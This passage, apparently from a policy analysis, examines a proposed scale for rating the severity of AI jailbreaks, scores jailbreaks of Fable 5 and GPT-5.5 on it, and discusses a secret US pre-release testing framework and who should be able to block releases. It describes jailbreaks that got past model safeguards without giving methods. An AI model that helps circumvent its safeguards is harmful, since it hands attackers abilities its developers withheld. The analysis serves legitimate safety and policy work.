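| CJS-3 | High |
| CJS-4 | Critical |

Anthropic can raise the calculated level but not lower it. It might raise the level for a jailbreak that exposes a critical new flaw, that the company can't repair soon, or that becomes much more dangerous when combined with another.

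Capability gain matters more than the other axes because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated level 0 regardless of the rest. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that found the flaw in December 2021 would get a score on all four axes. Today the same jailbreak would score zero on capability gain, so it would be rated level 0 even if it worked on the first attempt and anyone could find the jailbreak online.

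Scoring the capability gain at zero makes sense if the model can find only Log4Shell, which every scanner detects. But if testers try a technique only on flaws like that, they will always score its gain at zero, even if it would be dangerous on harder code.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

Anthropic's published explanation of the scale gives no score for the jailbreak that led to the June order. The public evidence allows a rough estimate, and AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 makes a useful comparison:

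| Axis | Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 | AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero on the published results, because weaker models did the same | Probably well above zero, because GPT-5.5 was among the strongest models on sale |
| Breadth | Fairly low: several flaws, but similar work each time | High: every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied |
| Ease of weaponisation | Probably low: several manual steps and one exploit demonstration | Unclear, though it worked in long sessions where the model acts by itself |
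| Discoverability | Zero if Amazon keeps the technique secret | Zero if AISI keeps the technique secret |

On these estimates, Amazon's finding would be level 0 and AISI's would be considerably higher. Yet Amazon's finding led to a model being taken off the market, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 despite AISI's. OpenAI had tried to fix the weakness before the release, though, so AISI's jailbreak may no longer have worked on the version customers got.

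The score of zero for Amazon's finding is provisional because Anthropic has not published a trial of the technique on harder code. An assessor who took the administration's fears seriously would run that trial before scoring the finding.

### Weaknesses in the scale

The baseline for capability gain rises whenever someone releases a better model. OpenAI could use Anthropic's latest model as its baseline, and Anthropic could then use OpenAI's as the baseline for its next model. Suppose that each new model, once jailbroken, can do one more of ten dangerous tasks than the best model before it. Every jailbreak would get a low score for capability gain, because it adds only one task to what attackers could already do. But after five releases, attackers could do five tasks that they couldn't do at the start.

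A moving baseline is still right for deciding whether to block a task today. Fixing a jailbreak that unlocks only what Kimi K3.1 Pro can do protects fewer people now than it would have in June, because Kimi's weights were released in November. But defenders also need to know how much more dangerous attackers have become, so developers could also report a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026.

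Comparisons with weaker models should also account for those models' own safeguards. A jailbreak should score lower if an open-weight model that anyone can download and run without safeguards can do the same task. A hosted model that can do the task but refuses to do it for ordinary customers shouldn't lower the score, because it gives an attacker no help.

The rule against lowering a level gives less protection than it appears to, because the developer can still choose low scores for the axes. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4 and a jailbreak gets the maximum on every axis except capability gain. A 1 for capability gain brings its total to 13 out of 16, but with a 0, the assessor ignores the other 12 points and calls the jailbreak informational. The developer would be choosing between those scores for its own model, and it has a product to protect.

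Anthropic began drafting the scale just after losing two models to a jailbreak it considered minor, so it had an obvious interest in a system that separates minor jailbreaks from serious ones. That interest doesn't make the scale wrong, but it suggests that somebody else should assign the capability score, or at least that developers should publish their scores and reasons. Outside researchers who report jailbreaks to Anthropic would also need a way to dispute a grade.

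The scale also doesn't specify what should happen at each level. Anthropic proposes using it to decide how quickly to respond to a jailbreak. For the most severe jailbreaks, it would start putting preliminary defences in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid or a banking system, which would come long after the decision to release the model. Governments would still have to choose the level at which a developer must delay a release or withdraw a model.

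### The June 2 order and its secret review

President Trump's executive order of June 2 gave the federal government a formal role in testing AI models before release, but no power to block a release. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order explicitly creates no authority to require a licence or advance approval for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used separate powers under export law to demand a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

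Under the June 2 order, officials use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models to cover. The developer of a covered model can voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14.

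Thirty days is plenty of time for the kind of test that was missing in April. Government testers could run several attacks as long as AISI's and check the repairs. They would need the final safeguards as well as the model, which Anthropic has promised to provide. A month is much less adequate for testing whether safeguards would hold against a foreign intelligence service that can keep trying for a year.

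Agencies had 60 days to design the process. On August 3 the White House announced that the design was finished but didn't release the document, the testing measures or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The next day, officials met representatives of more than ten companies. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

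The threshold for covering a model is also secret. The Treasury and the defence and homeland security departments lead the work on it, and the Commerce Department and two White House offices advise them. In August, the White House had still not put any one department or official in charge of dealing with AI developers.

For now, the review applies only to closed models, whose weights the developer keeps. It leaves out open-weight models, for which advance testing matters most because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A voluntary American scheme would have little influence over Moonshot or Zhipu AI, but it could cover American developers who publish their weights.

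The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish it, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Large companies could therefore prepare for rules that smaller competitors hadn't seen. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train its model to do well on them, but those reasons don't justify hiding what happens when a model fails.

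Little has been published about how the review has worked since August, so outsiders can't tell what safeguards a model needs in order to pass, or whether officials have asked any company to delay a launch.

The scheme may also be less voluntary than it looks. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that companies can't realistically refuse once the White House decides a model threatens national security. In late June, before the framework existed, the government got OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, some of whom officials approved individually. OpenAI had good reason to agree after what had just happened to Anthropic.

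### Who should be able to block a release

Companies and legislators have proposed replacing these informal arrangements with law, but they disagree about how much power the law should give the government. According to 高, Anthropic wants mandatory testing, independent evaluation and government authority to block high-risk models. It opposes scrapping state AI safety laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong.

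OpenAI wants one set of national rules to replace the differing state laws. In its policy proposals, it calls for mandatory requirements that depend on a model's abilities, and supports state legislation until Congress acts. SB 813, one of the California bills it backs, would help create a system of independent safety assessments. Mandatory testing doesn't by itself give anyone the power to block a release, since a law could require a company to publish bad results and still let it sell the model.

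Google would prefer that an independent body check voluntary safety audits, with support from industry and supervision by the federal government. Through an alliance that supports open-weight models, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have argued against restricting models too early, because they think open models improve competition and cyber defence. Members of both parties in the House of Representatives support a bill called the FRONTIER Act.

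Voluntary audits would be quicker to set up than a licensing system and could give developers better evidence. But they wouldn't have settled either of the disputed decisions of 2026. OpenAI already had an outside test of GPT-5.5 and released the model without the retest. When the government considered Fable 5 in June, it had the means to take the model off the market but no published standard for doing so.

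A blocking power with clear conditions could have helped in both cases. In April, a regulator could have delayed GPT-5.5 for a few days until AISI had tested a correctly configured copy. In June, officials would have had to show Anthropic their evidence and tell it what to fix, and Anthropic could have challenged them. Such a law would also need a deadline, because defenders can't use a strong hosted model while a regulator delays it, and open-weight models continue to catch up in the meantime.
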